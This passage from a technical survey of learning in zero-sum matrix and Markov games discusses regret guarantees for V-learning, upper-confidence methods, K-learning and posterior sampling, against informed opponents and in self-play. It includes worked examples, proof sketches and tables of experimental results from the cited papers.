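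This regret is measured in the regularised game. If the penalty has strength $\beta$ and the reference policy is uniform, the duality gap in the original matrix game can be larger by up to $2\beta \ln d$ with $d$ actions per player. For $\beta = 0.01$ and ten actions, that is 0.046 per round, or 460 over 10,000 rounds. A smaller $\beta$ reduces this difference but raises the logarithmic regret, which is proportional to $1/\beta$. Choosing $\beta$ to balance the two gives a total of about $\sqrt{T}$, which is consistent with the worst-case limit.

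### An opponent who does not cooperate

These guarantees assume that both players follow the prescribed rule. If only one does, that player can still learn a best response to an opponent whose policy settles down. An opponent with a fixed policy is equivalent to one with a single action in each state, so an uncoupled rule that converges to an equilibrium in every zero-sum game also converges here, where the equilibrium is a best response. Sayin and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Zhang all prove such a property for their rules. The results of Sayin and colleagues and of Zhang require only that the opponent's policy eventually converges.

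A learner cannot guarantee even low external regret against an opponent who keeps changing strategy. One example is a game with two rooms and $H$ steps. In each step, the row player picks the left or right door, and the column player picks a rule that sets where each door leads. The doors may lead to different rooms or to the same one. The row player sees the rooms but not the rules, and wins 1 if it finishes in the first room.

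Suppose the column player has a secret sequence of doors. In each episode, it picks at random which room will count as "on course" after each step, except that the first room always counts at the end. It then chooses rules that keep the row player on course only while the row player follows the sequence. Until the last step, each room is equally likely whichever doors the row player picks, so the row player learns nothing about the sequence before the final payoff. With 20 steps there are about a million sequences, and the row player needs half a million episodes on average to find the right one, while the best fixed policy would have won every episode.

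*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian et al., 2020) proved that a learner who can't see the opponent's actions needs a number of episodes exponential in the horizon $H$ to achieve sublinear external regret. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) found that this exponential dependence remains even if the learner's regret is measured against only a few policies and the opponent chooses from only a few. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes is possible when either set of policies is small.

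Computation is a separate obstacle. Bai, Jin and Yu constructed a game with two states and two actions per player in which finding a best response to a fixed opponent with a memory is as hard as learning parity with noise. In that problem, a learner must find a hidden set of positions in random bit strings. For each string, the learner gets a report, sometimes wrong, of whether those positions contain an odd number of ones. Nobody knows a fast method, and cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the problem. If no fast method exists, the same construction also rules out any fast algorithm with sublinear external regret, even when the opponent fixes all its policies before play begins.

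In matrix games, the simplest way to reach an equilibrium was to give each player a rule with low regret against any opponent. In Markov games, no efficient algorithm can guarantee this if the parity problem is as hard as it seems. V-learning avoids this obstacle because its bandits need low regret only within each state, measured with the current value estimates. This is weaker than low regret for whole policies, but it is enough to find an equilibrium when both players use V-learning.

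A player who aims only for the value of the game avoids both obstacles. In the rooms example, the column player could always send the row player to the second room, so the value is 0. A row player who never finds the sequence earns 0 in every episode and has no Nash regret. Tian and colleagues adapted V-learning to an arbitrary opponent and bounded the Nash regret by order $K^{2/3}$, regardless of how many actions the opponent has. The learner has to adjust more aggressively than in self-play, where symmetry between the players helps the proof.

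*Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) improves the regret rate to $\sqrt{K}$, with a bound of order $H^{3/2} S \sqrt{mK}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the learner's number of actions. Ignoring every factor except $K$, the average shortfall per episode falls to 0.01 after 10,000 episodes at this rate, compared with a million at $K^{2/3}$. The learner keeps several candidate predictions of its future losses, each with its own policy, and combines planning over the whole game with planning in single states.

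The bound also holds for the more demanding benchmark introduced earlier, which limits the opponent to the policies it has played. Previous work achieved a $\sqrt{K}$ bound for this benchmark only when the opponent changed moderately.

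## What can a posterior-sampling player guarantee against an arbitrary opponent?

Upper-confidence methods and some modified bandit rules can bring a player close to the value of the game whatever the opponent does. Posterior sampling is a simpler method with the same aim, and it works very well for a single learner in a fixed environment. Against an opponent, its guarantee depends on what the opponent knows about the game.

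### Drawing a game and playing its equilibrium

William Thompson proposed posterior sampling in 1933 for choosing between two treatments. In a matrix game, the row player starts with a prior over the possible payoff matrices. It then repeats three steps in every round:

1. It draws a complete matrix $\tilde A_t$ from its posterior, which is the prior updated with the payoffs it has seen.
2. It computes an equilibrium strategy for that matrix, $x_t \in \arg\max_x \min_y x^\top \tilde A_t\, y$.
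3. It draws an action from $x_t$, sees the opponent's action and a noisy payoff, and updates its beliefs about that one entry.

Suppose the prior for each entry is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. After three payoffs that average 0.8, the posterior for that entry has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.5. After 99 payoffs with the same average, the mean is 0.79 and the standard deviation 0.1. Draws therefore vary much more for entries the player has rarely observed than for those it has observed often. The player explores only when this variation makes a neglected action look worth playing, as it sometimes does.

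### Why a lone learner can rely on it

If the opponent has only one action, the game is an ordinary bandit problem. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0 and a second always pays $r$, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. In each round until it knows $r$, the learner samples $r = 1$ with probability 1/2 and, if it does, tries the second machine, which reveals $r$. If $r = -1$, the learner loses 1 once. If $r = 1$, it misses a payoff of 1 in each round before it first tries the second machine, which is one round on average. Its expected regret is therefore about 1, however long it plays.

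Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, turned this into a general argument. They divide the square of the learner's expected regret in a round by the information it expects to gain in that round about which action is best. If this information ratio never exceeds $\Gamma$ and the learner gains $g_t$ in round $t$, its regret in that round is at most $\sqrt{\Gamma g_t}$. The gains can't add up to more than the learner's initial uncertainty, the entropy of its beliefs about the best action, so

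$$\sum_{t=1}^T \sqrt{\Gamma g_t} \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma T \sum_t g_t} \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma T \cdot \text{entropy}} .$$

For $d$ machines with payoffs between 0 and 1, the information ratio is at most $d/2$. With ten machines and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 339 if the learner starts out thinking every machine is equally likely to be best. The bound is 165 if the learner starts out 90% sure that one machine is best and thinks the other nine are equally likely.

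### An opponent who hides a payoff

This argument requires the learner to gain information from any round in which it incurs large regret. In a game, the learner chooses only the row, and the opponent's choice of column determines which entry in that row the learner sees. Abe and colleagues point out that playing a sampled equilibrium need not produce the information that would correct a wrong estimate.

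O'Donoghue and colleagues constructed a game in which it never does. The row player knows every payoff except $r$, which is again equally likely to be 1 or −1:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $r$ | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | −1 |

If $r = 1$, top is better than bottom against both columns. The row player should always play top, the column player should always play right, and the value is 0. If $r = -1$, both players should mix evenly, and the value is −1/2.

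A posterior-sampling row player draws $r = 1$ half the time and plays top. The other half of the time it draws $r = -1$ and plays top or bottom with equal probability, so it plays bottom in a quarter of the rounds.

Now suppose that $r$ is 1 and the opponent knows it. The opponent always plays right, so the players never see the top-left payoff and the row player's beliefs about $r$ stay at 50–50. The row player keeps playing bottom a quarter of the time and loses 1 each time. Its Nash regret grows linearly, reaching 25 after 100 rounds and 250 after 1,000.

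Posterior sampling also did badly in less contrived games. O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested it, along with Exp3 and a method called K-learning, in their random-game experiment with an informed opponent and a "nature" player.

| Learner | Average payoff, informed opponent | Rounds with a negative payoff, informed opponent | Average payoff, nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 0.03 | 37.4% | 0.79 |
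| Exp3 | 0.18 | 19.5% | 1.09 |
| Upper-confidence exploration | 0.30 | 18.8% | 1.00 |
| K-learning | 0.42 | 5.1% | 0.94 |

### Acting on the most favourable game

Upper-confidence exploration avoids the trap because it never acts on a pessimistic guess. In the game above, the most favourable possibility is $r = 1$, so the player plays top. If $r$ is 1, playing top is the equilibrium strategy. If $r$ is −1, the opponent can either play right, which gives the row player 0 (more than the game's value of −1/2), or play left, which reveals $r$.

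In general, the player adds a bonus of about $\sqrt{2 \ln(2T^2mn)/N_{ij}}$ to the average payoff of each entry, where $N_{ij}$ is the number of times it has seen that entry and $m$ and $n$ are the players' numbers of actions. It then plays an equilibrium strategy $x$ for the resulting matrix $\tilde A$. If $v(A)$ is the value of the true game and the opponent plays $y$, we can split the player's Nash regret in that round into three parts:

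$$v(A) - x^\top A y = \underbrace{v(A) - v(\tilde A)}_{\text{difference in value}} + \underbrace{v(\tilde A) - x^\top \tilde A y}_{\text{at most } 0} + \underbrace{x^\top (\tilde A - A)\, y}_{\text{estimation error}} .$$

The middle part is never positive, because $x$ secures at least the value of $\tilde A$ against every $y$. The estimation error involves only the entries that the players are likely to visit. An entry's error after $N$ visits is about $1/\sqrt N$, so $N$ visits contribute about $\sqrt N$ in total. The sum over all $mn$ entries is largest, at about $\sqrt{mnT}$, when the players visit them equally often.

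Posterior sampling fails to control the difference in value. With high probability, every entry of the upper-confidence matrix is at least as large as the true entry. Raising a payoff can't lower the value of a game, so $v(\tilde A) \ge v(A)$ and the difference is at most 0. A sampled matrix can have entries below the true ones, so its value can be lower than $v(A)$. When $r$ is 1 and the player draws −1, the difference in value is $0 - (-1/2) = 1/2$. The estimation error is zero because the opponent avoids the unknown entry, so all of the player's regret comes from sampling too low a payoff.

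The upper-confidence player therefore has worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{mnT}$, up to logarithms, even if the opponent knows the matrix. Unlike the bound for Exp3, this bound grows with the opponent's number of actions, but the upper-confidence player still earned more than Exp3 against the informed opponent in the experiment.

An informed opponent can still make the method lose about $\sqrt T$ in easy games. Maiti and colleagues use a game with payoffs of 2/3 for top against left, 1/3 for bottom against right, and 0 otherwise. For about half the rounds, the opponent plays close to its equilibrium strategy, so the learner sees all four entries. But the learner sees top against left least often, and the larger bonus there makes it play top slightly less than the ideal one third of the time. The opponent then plays the best response to this error for the remaining rounds. With 10,000 rounds,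 if the probability of top is 0.015 too low, the learner loses about 0.01 per round.

K-learning is optimistic in a smoother way. Let $a_i$ be the unknown payoffs in row $i$, and let

$$K_i(y) = \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{a_i^\top y}\big]$$

under the player's current beliefs. The player finds the column mix $y$ and the temperature $\tau$ that minimise $\tau \ln \sum_i e^{K_i(y/\tau)}$, and plays row $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{K_i(y/\tau)}$. The exponential gives more weight to high payoffs than to low ones. For example, a payoff equally likely to be 1 or −1 counts as 0.43 at a temperature of 1, although its mean is 0. In the game with the hidden payoff, K-learning always plays top and has no regret if $r = 1$.

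The Bayesian regret of K-learning is also of order $\sqrt{mnT}$, up to logarithms. O'Donoghue and colleagues present this as a bound against any opponent, but their proof assumes that the opponent's strategy depends only on the history that both players have seen. The proof therefore doesn't cover an opponent who knows the matrix, even though K-learning had the best results against such an opponent in the experiment. The proof for upper-confidence exploration doesn't need this assumption.

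O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, test whether a strategy is optimistic enough by comparing an optimistic estimate of its payoff with the expected value of the game under the player's beliefs. In the example, the expected value is −1/4, the average of 0 and −1/2. Always playing top has an estimate of 0 and passes. The even mix has an estimate of −1/2 and fails, so half the time posterior sampling plays a strategy that fails the test. Their algorithm plays the strategy with the highest estimate in every round. It had the lowest regret of five methods in a random game with 50 actions per player, both in self-play and against an informed opponent.

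Another remedy is to draw several samples of each payoff and use the largest, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games*. They studied a player who sees the opponent's action, samples the payoffs that its own actions would have earned against that action, and uses them in regret matching. They found a two-by-two game in which, with some fixed probability, a player who draws only one sample of each payoff chooses the worse row in every round against a best-responding opponent.

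The same trick would nearly eliminate the regret in the game with the hidden payoff. If the player drew $r$ ten times in each round and used the largest draw, it would wrongly use −1 in only one round out of 1,024 on average. Its expected regret after 1,000 rounds would be about 0.5 instead of 250.

### A guarantee on average over games

*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for posterior sampling without added optimism, in Markov games with episodes of $H$ steps. At the start of each episode, the row player draws a complete game from its posterior, solves it by Shapley's recursion and uses the resulting policy until the episode ends. Both players see all states, actions and payoffs, and the opponent may use any learning algorithm that chooses its policy from this shared history.

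The proof relies on the posterior-sampling lemma. Given the history, the true game and the sampled game have the same probability distribution, because the player samples from its posterior over the true game. Any quantity that depends only on the game and the history therefore has the same expected value for both. The lemma comes from work on single learners, including *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013).

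For a matrix game, the rest of the argument uses the same three parts as before.

1. The value of a game is a quantity of this kind, so $v(A)$ and $v(\tilde A)$ have the same expectation. The difference in value can be positive in some rounds, but it averages to zero.
2. The middle part is still at most 0, because the player's strategy is optimal in the sampled game.
3. With high probability, the true game lies close to the observed averages. By the lemma, the sampled game does too, so the two games are close to each other on the entries that the players often visit.

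The lemma replaces the inequality $v(\tilde A) \ge v(A)$ with an equality that holds only on average. The player never has to compute a bonus or a confidence interval, since these appear only in the proof.

In a Markov game, the estimation error includes errors in the transition probabilities. Yueh and colleagues handle these with a method from *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013), which replaces the sampled transitions with the true ones one step at a time. An error in one step's transition probabilities costs at most $H$ times its size, since at most $H$ steps of payoffs remain. With $S$ states and payoffs between −1 and 1, the Bayesian regret over $K$ episodes is at most

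$$37\, H S \sqrt{mnHK \ln(SmnHK)} .$$

The constants are so large that the bound is useful only for its rate. Yueh and colleagues tested the method on a pursuit game in which two players each move in four directions on a three-by-three grid, which gives 81 states. A player can lose at most 20 in a ten-step episode, and the bound falls below that only after about 12 billion episodes.

Posterior sampling takes less computation than upper-confidence methods because it solves one ordinary zero-sum game per episode, while they have to search a set of plausible games for a favourable one. *Posterior Sampling for Competitive RL* (Qiu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to games with too many states to list and to players who see only part of the state.

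### Games without a fixed end

If play never stops, there is no natural moment to draw a new game. In *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling* (Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar, 2021), the player divides play into phases and draws a new game at the start of each. A phase ends when it has lasted one round longer than the previous one, or when the number of visits to some combination of state and actions has doubled. Phases are short at first, when a sample is likely to be wrong, and become longer as the player learns.

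The first rule also solves a problem in the proof. A phase's length depends on what happens during it, and therefore on the sampled game, so the posterior-sampling lemma does not apply to the value earned over the phase. But the rule limits each phase to at most one round more than the previous one, and the player knows this limit before it draws the game. The proof uses the limit in place of the actual length.

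The player's regret is its total shortfall from the long-run average payoff it could secure if it knew the game. After $T$ rounds, its Bayesian regret is of order $wS\sqrt{mnT}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $w$ bounds how much the current state can affect its total payoff. The best earlier method under the same assumption had regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

The assumption is that the opponent can't trap the player. For any fixed opponent policy, the player must have some policy that takes it from any state to any other in bounded expected time. Otherwise one early mistake could leave the player in a bad state forever. This assumption is much weaker than the one behind the last-iterate rates for independent learners, which requires every state to be reachable whatever policies the players use.

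### What the opponent knows

Posterior sampling has low Bayesian regret against every learning algorithm, even though it loses 1/4 per round in a two-by-two game. To see how both can be true, suppose the opponent in that game does not know $r$ and always plays right. The table shows the row player's expected regret in a round for each pair of true and sampled $r$.

| True $r$ | Drawn $r$ | Row player's strategy | Expected payoff | Value of the game | Regret |
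|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Top | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | Even mix | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 1 | Top | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| −1 | −1 | Even mix | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

If $r = 1$, the regret averages +1/4 per round, as before. If $r = -1$, it averages −1/4, because the opponent does not mix as it should, so the row player earns more than the value of the game. After 1,000 rounds, the regret is +250 in one game and −250 in the other. These cancel in the Bayesian regret, which is zero, but the worst-case regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

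In a game, negative regret in one matrix can cancel equally large positive regret in another, so a bound on Bayesian regret does little to limit the regret in any particular matrix. This cancellation can't happen to a learner with no opponent, because its expected regret is never negative. If two environments are equally likely and such a learner's Bayesian regret is 100, its expected regret in either one is at most 200.

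An opponent that knows $r$ can avoid the unfavourable half of the table. It plays right if $r = 1$ and mixes evenly if $r = -1$. The row player's regret per round is then 1/4 if $r = 1$ and zero if $r = -1$, so its Bayesian regret is 1/8 per round, or 125 after 1,000 rounds.

The theorems don't cover this opponent, because its actions carry information about the game that the history does not contain. The opponent is certain to play right ten times in a row if $r = 1$, but does so with probability 1/1,024 if $r = -1$. After seeing those plays, someone who knew the opponent was informed would be 99.9% sure that $r = 1$. The posterior-sampling player updates its beliefs only from payoffs, so it still draws $r = -1$ half the time. The true game and the sampled game no longer have the same distribution given the history, so the lemma fails.

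The difference also appears in the definition of regret. If $R(A, \pi)$ is the player's expected Nash regret in game $A$ against an opponent that uses the algorithm $\pi$, the theorems bound the left-hand side of

$$\sup_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_A\big[ R(A, \pi) \big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_A\Big[ \sup_\pi R(A, \pi) \Big] .$$

The opponent must choose one algorithm for all the games that the prior allows on the left-hand side, but may choose a different algorithm for each game on the right-hand side, as an informed opponent does. In the example, the left-hand side is zero and the right-hand side is at least $T/8$.

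The guarantee depends on what the opponent knows about the game. The proof for episodes still works if the opponent sees the row player's policy before each episode, because that policy depends on the sampled game and the history, so it gives the opponent no new information about the true game.

An informed opponent does not always cause linear regret. In the pursuit game, Yueh and colleagues also tested posterior sampling against an opponent who knew the true game and played its equilibrium policy. The row player's regret was higher than against the two opponents who had to learn, but it still grew more slowly than the number of episodes. The opponent could withhold little information in that game because the players knew the payoffs from the start and each player's movements did not depend on the other's action. The row player could therefore learn how its own moves worked whatever the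 opponent did.

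## What is guaranteed when both players use posterior sampling at once?

An opponent who knows the game can exploit a posterior-sampling player. When both players sample from beliefs based on the same record, neither has that advantage. Yueh and colleagues proved that each then earns close to the value of the game, on average over games drawn from the prior. But two players can both earn the value while playing badly, so the result does not show that either is near equilibrium.

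### One bound from two sides

The players play $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each in an unknown Markov game with $S$ states, where the row player has $m$ actions and the column player has $n$. Both start from the same prior and see every state, action and payoff, so they always hold the same posterior. Each follows the one-player procedure, separately drawing a game from the posterior at the start of every episode and playing its side of an equilibrium of that game.

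The two policies in use come from different games, so together they need not be an equilibrium of any game. If $R_K$ is the row player's Nash regret over all $K$ episodes, the theorem says that

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R_K]\big| \le 37\, H S \sqrt{mnHK \ln(SmnHK)} .$$

The expectation is over the prior, the players' draws, and the randomness of play. The right-hand side is the bound for a single posterior-sampling player against an arbitrary learner. The absolute value on the left is new, and it bounds the regret in both directions.

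The proof is easiest to see in a matrix game. Let $\tilde A^r$ be the row player's draw and $x$ the strategy it plays, and let $\tilde A^c$ and $y$ be the column player's. By the posterior-sampling lemma, the values of $A$, $\tilde A^r$ and $\tilde A^c$ all have the same expectation. In its own draw, the row player secures at least the value against any reply, so $x^\top \tilde A^r y \ge v(\tilde A^r)$. The column player likewise concedes at most the value in its draw, so $x^\top \tilde A^c y \le v(\tilde A^c)$. Together these give

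$$\mathbb{E}\big[x^\top (\tilde A^c - A)\, y\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[v(A) - x^\top A y\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[x^\top (\tilde A^r - A)\, y\big] .$$

The middle term is the row player's expected regret in the round. Each outer term compares a sampled game with the true one on the entries the players visit, so both shrink as the players gather data, as in the one-player proof. In the Markov game, Yueh and colleagues define a range around the observed averages. The true game falls outside this range with probability at most $1/K$ in each episode, and these cases add at most $4H$ to the total.

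The same result follows more directly from the one-player bound. The two players' Nash regrets sum to zero, so the bound limits $R_K$ from above when applied to the row player and from below when applied to the column player. The theorem therefore gives neither player more protection than they already have alone.

### What a regret near zero leaves open

Two players who always play rock have no regret, although each could win every round by switching to paper. More generally, if both players follow the same rule in a game that treats them alike, such as rock-paper-scissors, neither has an edge. The expected payoff in every round is then zero, which is the value of the game, so expected regret is exactly zero however bad the rule is. The same holds on average over a prior that treats the players alike, such as one that draws every entry of a square matrix independently from a normal distribution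 with mean 0. In these cases the theorem holds for any rule that both players share, not only posterior sampling.

A self-play experiment therefore needs another measure. O'Donoghue and colleagues ran rock-paper-scissors with noisy payoffs for 1,000 rounds, averaged over 100 runs, and plotted the KL divergence between the players' strategies and the equilibrium. Posterior sampling did well in self-play, while two Exp3 players stayed at a roughly constant distance from equilibrium and took turns winning. But posterior sampling lost heavily in the same game against an opponent who knew the payoffs and always played the best response.

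Yueh and colleagues tested an asymmetric pursuit game on a three-by-three grid, in which the row player wants to be far from the column player and the column player wants to be close. At each of the ten steps, the row player earns the straight-line distance between them divided by $\sqrt 8$, which is 1 when they stand in opposite corners. A player who picks a direction moves that way with probability 0.75, the opposite way with probability 0.05 and to each side with probability 0.1. A player who leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. The movement probabilities are the only part of the game that the players don't know.

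The row player always used posterior sampling. The table shows how it did against three kinds of column player, averaged over 50 runs.

| Column player | How it chooses its policy | Row player's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Knows the true game and plays its equilibrium policy | Highest |
| Posterior sampling | Solves its own draw from the posterior | Stays close to zero |
| Fictitious play | Estimates the game and the opponent's habits in each state from past frequencies, then best-responds | Lowest |

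Yueh and colleagues read the middle row as a sign that the two samplers are about evenly matched, and conclude that the fictitious player was not learning the game well. The fictitious player never explores on purpose, which may explain its poor result.

The first row is the most informative about the quality of the row player's policy. Against an equilibrium opponent, the row player can't earn more than the value on average, so its expected regret in each episode is never negative and good episodes can't offset bad ones. But this test can still miss a weakness. For example, in matching pennies every strategy, even always showing heads, earns the value against an even mix. Yueh and colleagues plotted only regret, so their results don't show how much a best-responding opponent could have won from either player.

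### Separate draws and shared draws

Posterior sampling failed against an informed opponent in the game with one hidden payoff, and the same game shows what changes when both players sample. The payoff $r$ for top against left is equally likely to be 1 or −1, bottom against right pays −1, and the other two entries are 0. O'Donoghue and colleagues left open how posterior sampling would do here in self-play, but a short calculation from the definitions gives the answer.

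As before, the row player plays top three quarters of the time. A column player who draws $r = 1$ plays right, and one who draws $r = -1$ mixes evenly, so the column player plays left a quarter of the time. If the two players draw separately, they meet at the hidden entry with probability $3/4 \times 1/4 = 3/16$ per round. If they share one draw, they can meet there only when $r = -1$, and then with probability 1/4, so the overall probability is 1/8 per round.

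Once the players see $r$, they know the whole game and play its equilibrium. Until then, each uses the wrong strategy half the time, and a wrong strategy can lower its payoff by 1/2 against the best reply. Each player therefore adds 1/4 per round to the expected duality gap.

| Who draws what | Chance of seeing $r$ in a round | Average rounds until the players see it | Duality gap per round until then | Total gap |
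|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players, separate draws | 3/16 | 5.3 | 1/2 | 2.7 |
| Both players, one shared draw | 1/8 | 8 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Row player only, informed opponent, $r = 1$ | 0 | Never | 1/4 | Grows without limit |

Self-play thus removes the linear loss in this game, but low regret does not imply a small gap. If $r = 1$ and the players draw separately, the payoffs of 1 and −1 each occur with probability 3/16, so the row player's expected regret is zero in every round even though the gap averages 1/2.

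A shared draw can be much worse than slow. Suppose the players know that two entries are 0 and that the other two are $s$ and $-s$, where $s$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | $s$ |
| **Bottom** | $-s$ | 0 |

The equilibrium is top against left if $s = 1$ and bottom against right if $s = -1$. Players who share a draw always play one of these two entries, both of which pay 0, so they never learn $s$. The value of the game is 0 either way, so their regret is always zero. Yet in half the rounds they play the equilibrium of the wrong game, and each could gain 1 by switching. The gap therefore averages 1 per round, however long they play.

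When the players draw their posterior samples separately, the samples disagree half the time. When they disagree, the players land on an entry that reveals $s$, so they learn $s$ in two rounds on average.

The bound of Yueh and colleagues would also hold for shared draws, because each side of the proof involves only one player's draw. The two players who never learn $s$ still satisfy it. Their failure to learn $s$ requires a prior that allows only two games. With a wider prior, some draws would have a mixed equilibrium and play would reach the other entries. Still, a program that controls both players has reason to draw a separate game for each. For a matrix game with a unique equilibrium, Abe and colleagues have bounded the cumulative duality gap itself.

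### What the proof relies on

Like the one-player bound, this bound requires both players to learn from the same history, which rules out an informed opponent. Each player must also see the other's actions to know which matrix entry a payoff belongs to.

The prior must also give the true frequencies of the games the players will face. Suppose both players of the hidden-payoff game start 99% sure that $r = 1$, but it is actually −1. They almost always play top against right, and they need about 200 rounds on average to discover their mistake. During those rounds the row player earns almost 0 a round in a game whose value is −1/2, so the column player loses about 98 more in total than it should. This adds only about 1 to the average loss if such games really make up 1% of cases, but the theorem no longer limits the loss if they are more common than the players believe.

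A stronger guarantee is possible when the players' learning problems are separate. Cohen, He and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games*, studied a non-zero-sum game with any number of players, each steering its own randomly moving state. Each player's costs depend on everyone's state, and all the states follow the same unknown law of motion. If all players use posterior sampling, each one's Bayesian regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of players. The resulting strategies also form a Nash equilibrium, so no player could lower its long-run average cost by deviating alone.

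This works because one player's actions never affect what another player observes, unlike in a matrix game. Each player therefore learns the law of motion from its own state, as it would if it were learning alone.

### Sampling over one's own actions

A player who sees only its own payoffs can't keep beliefs about a payoff matrix. The simplest alternative is to ignore the opponent and treat each of the player's own actions as a slot machine with a fixed payout rate. The player keeps a belief about each action's average payoff, draws one number from each belief and takes the action with the highest draw.

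The model behind these beliefs is wrong because an action's average payoff changes when the opponent changes strategy. Suppose that in matching pennies a player has shown heads 1,000 times for an average payoff of 0.5, and tails 100 times for an average of −0.5. The opponent then switches to always showing tails. Heads now loses every time, but its average falls slowly because it includes the 1,000 earlier rounds. If payoffs have noise of variance 1 and the player's beliefs assume this, the player takes roughly 1,000 rounds before it is likely to try tails again, losing 1 per round on average.

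Even with a single learner using posterior sampling, beliefs may never settle if the learner's model is wrong. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analysed a learner that uses posterior sampling to choose between two models of its environment. Depending on the case, its beliefs either settle on one model or keep changing forever.

Chen, Gao and Xiong (2024) proved in *No Algorithmic Collusion in Two-Player Blindfolded Game with Thompson Sampling* that two such learners still reach an equilibrium in certain two-by-two games. They were worried that firms' pricing algorithms might drift into charging above competitive prices, as simulations had found for some other learning rules. The firms in their model don't see each other's prices or profits, and may not know that a competitor exists.

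The theorem requires a unique pure equilibrium and no ties in the payoffs. It also requires that, for each player, the equilibrium action's advantage exceed the total effect of the opponent's choice. If $A_{ij}$ is the row player's payoff and the equilibrium is top against left, the condition for the row player is

$$|A_{12} - A_{11}| + |A_{22} - A_{21}| < A_{11} - A_{21} .$$

With probability one, each player's chance of choosing its equilibrium action then tends to 1. The proof has three parts:

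1. Each player tries both actions infinitely often, because a belief based on few trials is wide enough to produce a high draw now and then.
2. The average payoff of each action eventually stays close to the range of payoffs that the action can give. The condition keeps these ranges apart, so the equilibrium action pulls ahead for good.
3. Each player then faces an opponent who hardly changes, and the averages converge to the equilibrium payoffs.

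The condition, which Chen and colleagues call "somewhat artificial", is very restrictive. It implies that the equilibrium action's worst payoff is higher than the other action's best payoff, so a learner hardly needs to consider its opponent. In one of their simulated games, the row player gets 0.5 or 0.4 from its equilibrium action and 0.2 or 0.3 from its other action.

No zero-sum game can meet the condition for both players. The row player's condition requires every payoff in the top row to exceed every payoff in the bottom row, so the top-left payoff must be larger than the bottom-right payoff. The column player wants small payoffs, so its condition requires every payoff in the left column to be smaller than every payoff in the right column, which means the top-left payoff must be smaller than the bottom-right payoff.

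Players may also converge when the theorem's condition fails. Chen and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma that breaks the condition, because the equilibrium action always yields 0.1 more than the other while the opponent's choice changes the payoff by 0.3. The players still converged over 300,000 rounds, even when their priors favoured the wrong action. The simulations did not include a zero-sum game, and whether the condition is needed remains open.

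In O'Donoghue and colleagues' random games, a sampler of this kind averaged a payoff of −1.70 against the informed opponent, doing about as badly as the bandit rule that ignored its opponent. Against the "nature" player it averaged 1.16, better than any method that modelled the matrix.

### Sampling over the opponent's habits

Players who know the payoffs can instead hold beliefs about how the opponent plays. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, simulated two such players in matching pennies. Each starts with a uniform belief about how often the opponent shows heads. In each round, it draws a frequency from its belief, plays the best reply to that frequency, and updates the belief after seeing the opponent's coin. This is fictitious play with a sampled frequency in place of the observed one.

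In a single simulated run, the players' average play converged to the equilibrium. The means of both beliefs settled at one half, and the mean of such a belief is almost exactly the share of heads that the opponent has shown so far. Ortega and Braun concluded that the players themselves converge to the equilibrium, but their general argument requires each player to put nearly all its belief on the equilibrium already, while the simulated players started from uniform beliefs.

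A regret bound explains the averages better. Lewi, Kaplan and Mansour (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction* that the same rule, used to guess the next bit of any sequence, has regret at most of order $\sqrt T$. If the bits alternate for 10,000 rounds, for example, a fixed guess makes 5,000 mistakes and the rule makes about 40 more. In matching pennies, each player is trying to guess the other's coin, so the bound applies to both players' external regret, and their average strategies approach the even mix.

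When both players use Ortega and Braun's rule in a two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, there is a positive probability that the strategies they actually use fail to converge to that equilibrium. This follows from a theorem in Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*. The theorem covers any two players who see only each other's actions and whose rules meet three conditions: regret must be of order $\sqrt T$ against every opponent, the strategy may depend only on the round number and on how often the opponent has used each action, and the strategy must shift in a consistent direction as that frequency rises. Ortega and Braun's rule meets all three.

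The player's probability of showing heads never settles because the opponent's coins are random. Suppose the opponent mixes evenly and has shown heads 5,050 times in 10,000 rounds. An imbalance at least this large occurs by chance about a third of the time. The player's belief about the opponent's probability of heads now has mean 0.505 and standard deviation 0.005. A draw from it exceeds one half 84% of the time, so a player who wants to match shows heads with that probability. After a million rounds, an equally likely imbalance of 500,500 heads again gives 84%. However long play lasts, the player's probability of showing heads is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An opponent who could see that probability would win an average of 0.5 a round.

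A player with low regret has to react to such small imbalances, because they might mean that the opponent has recently started to show heads every time. A rule that ignored them would converge but lose too much to an opponent who did. Optimistic updates, which make the players' strategies converge under full information, don't solve the problem when players see only each other's actions.

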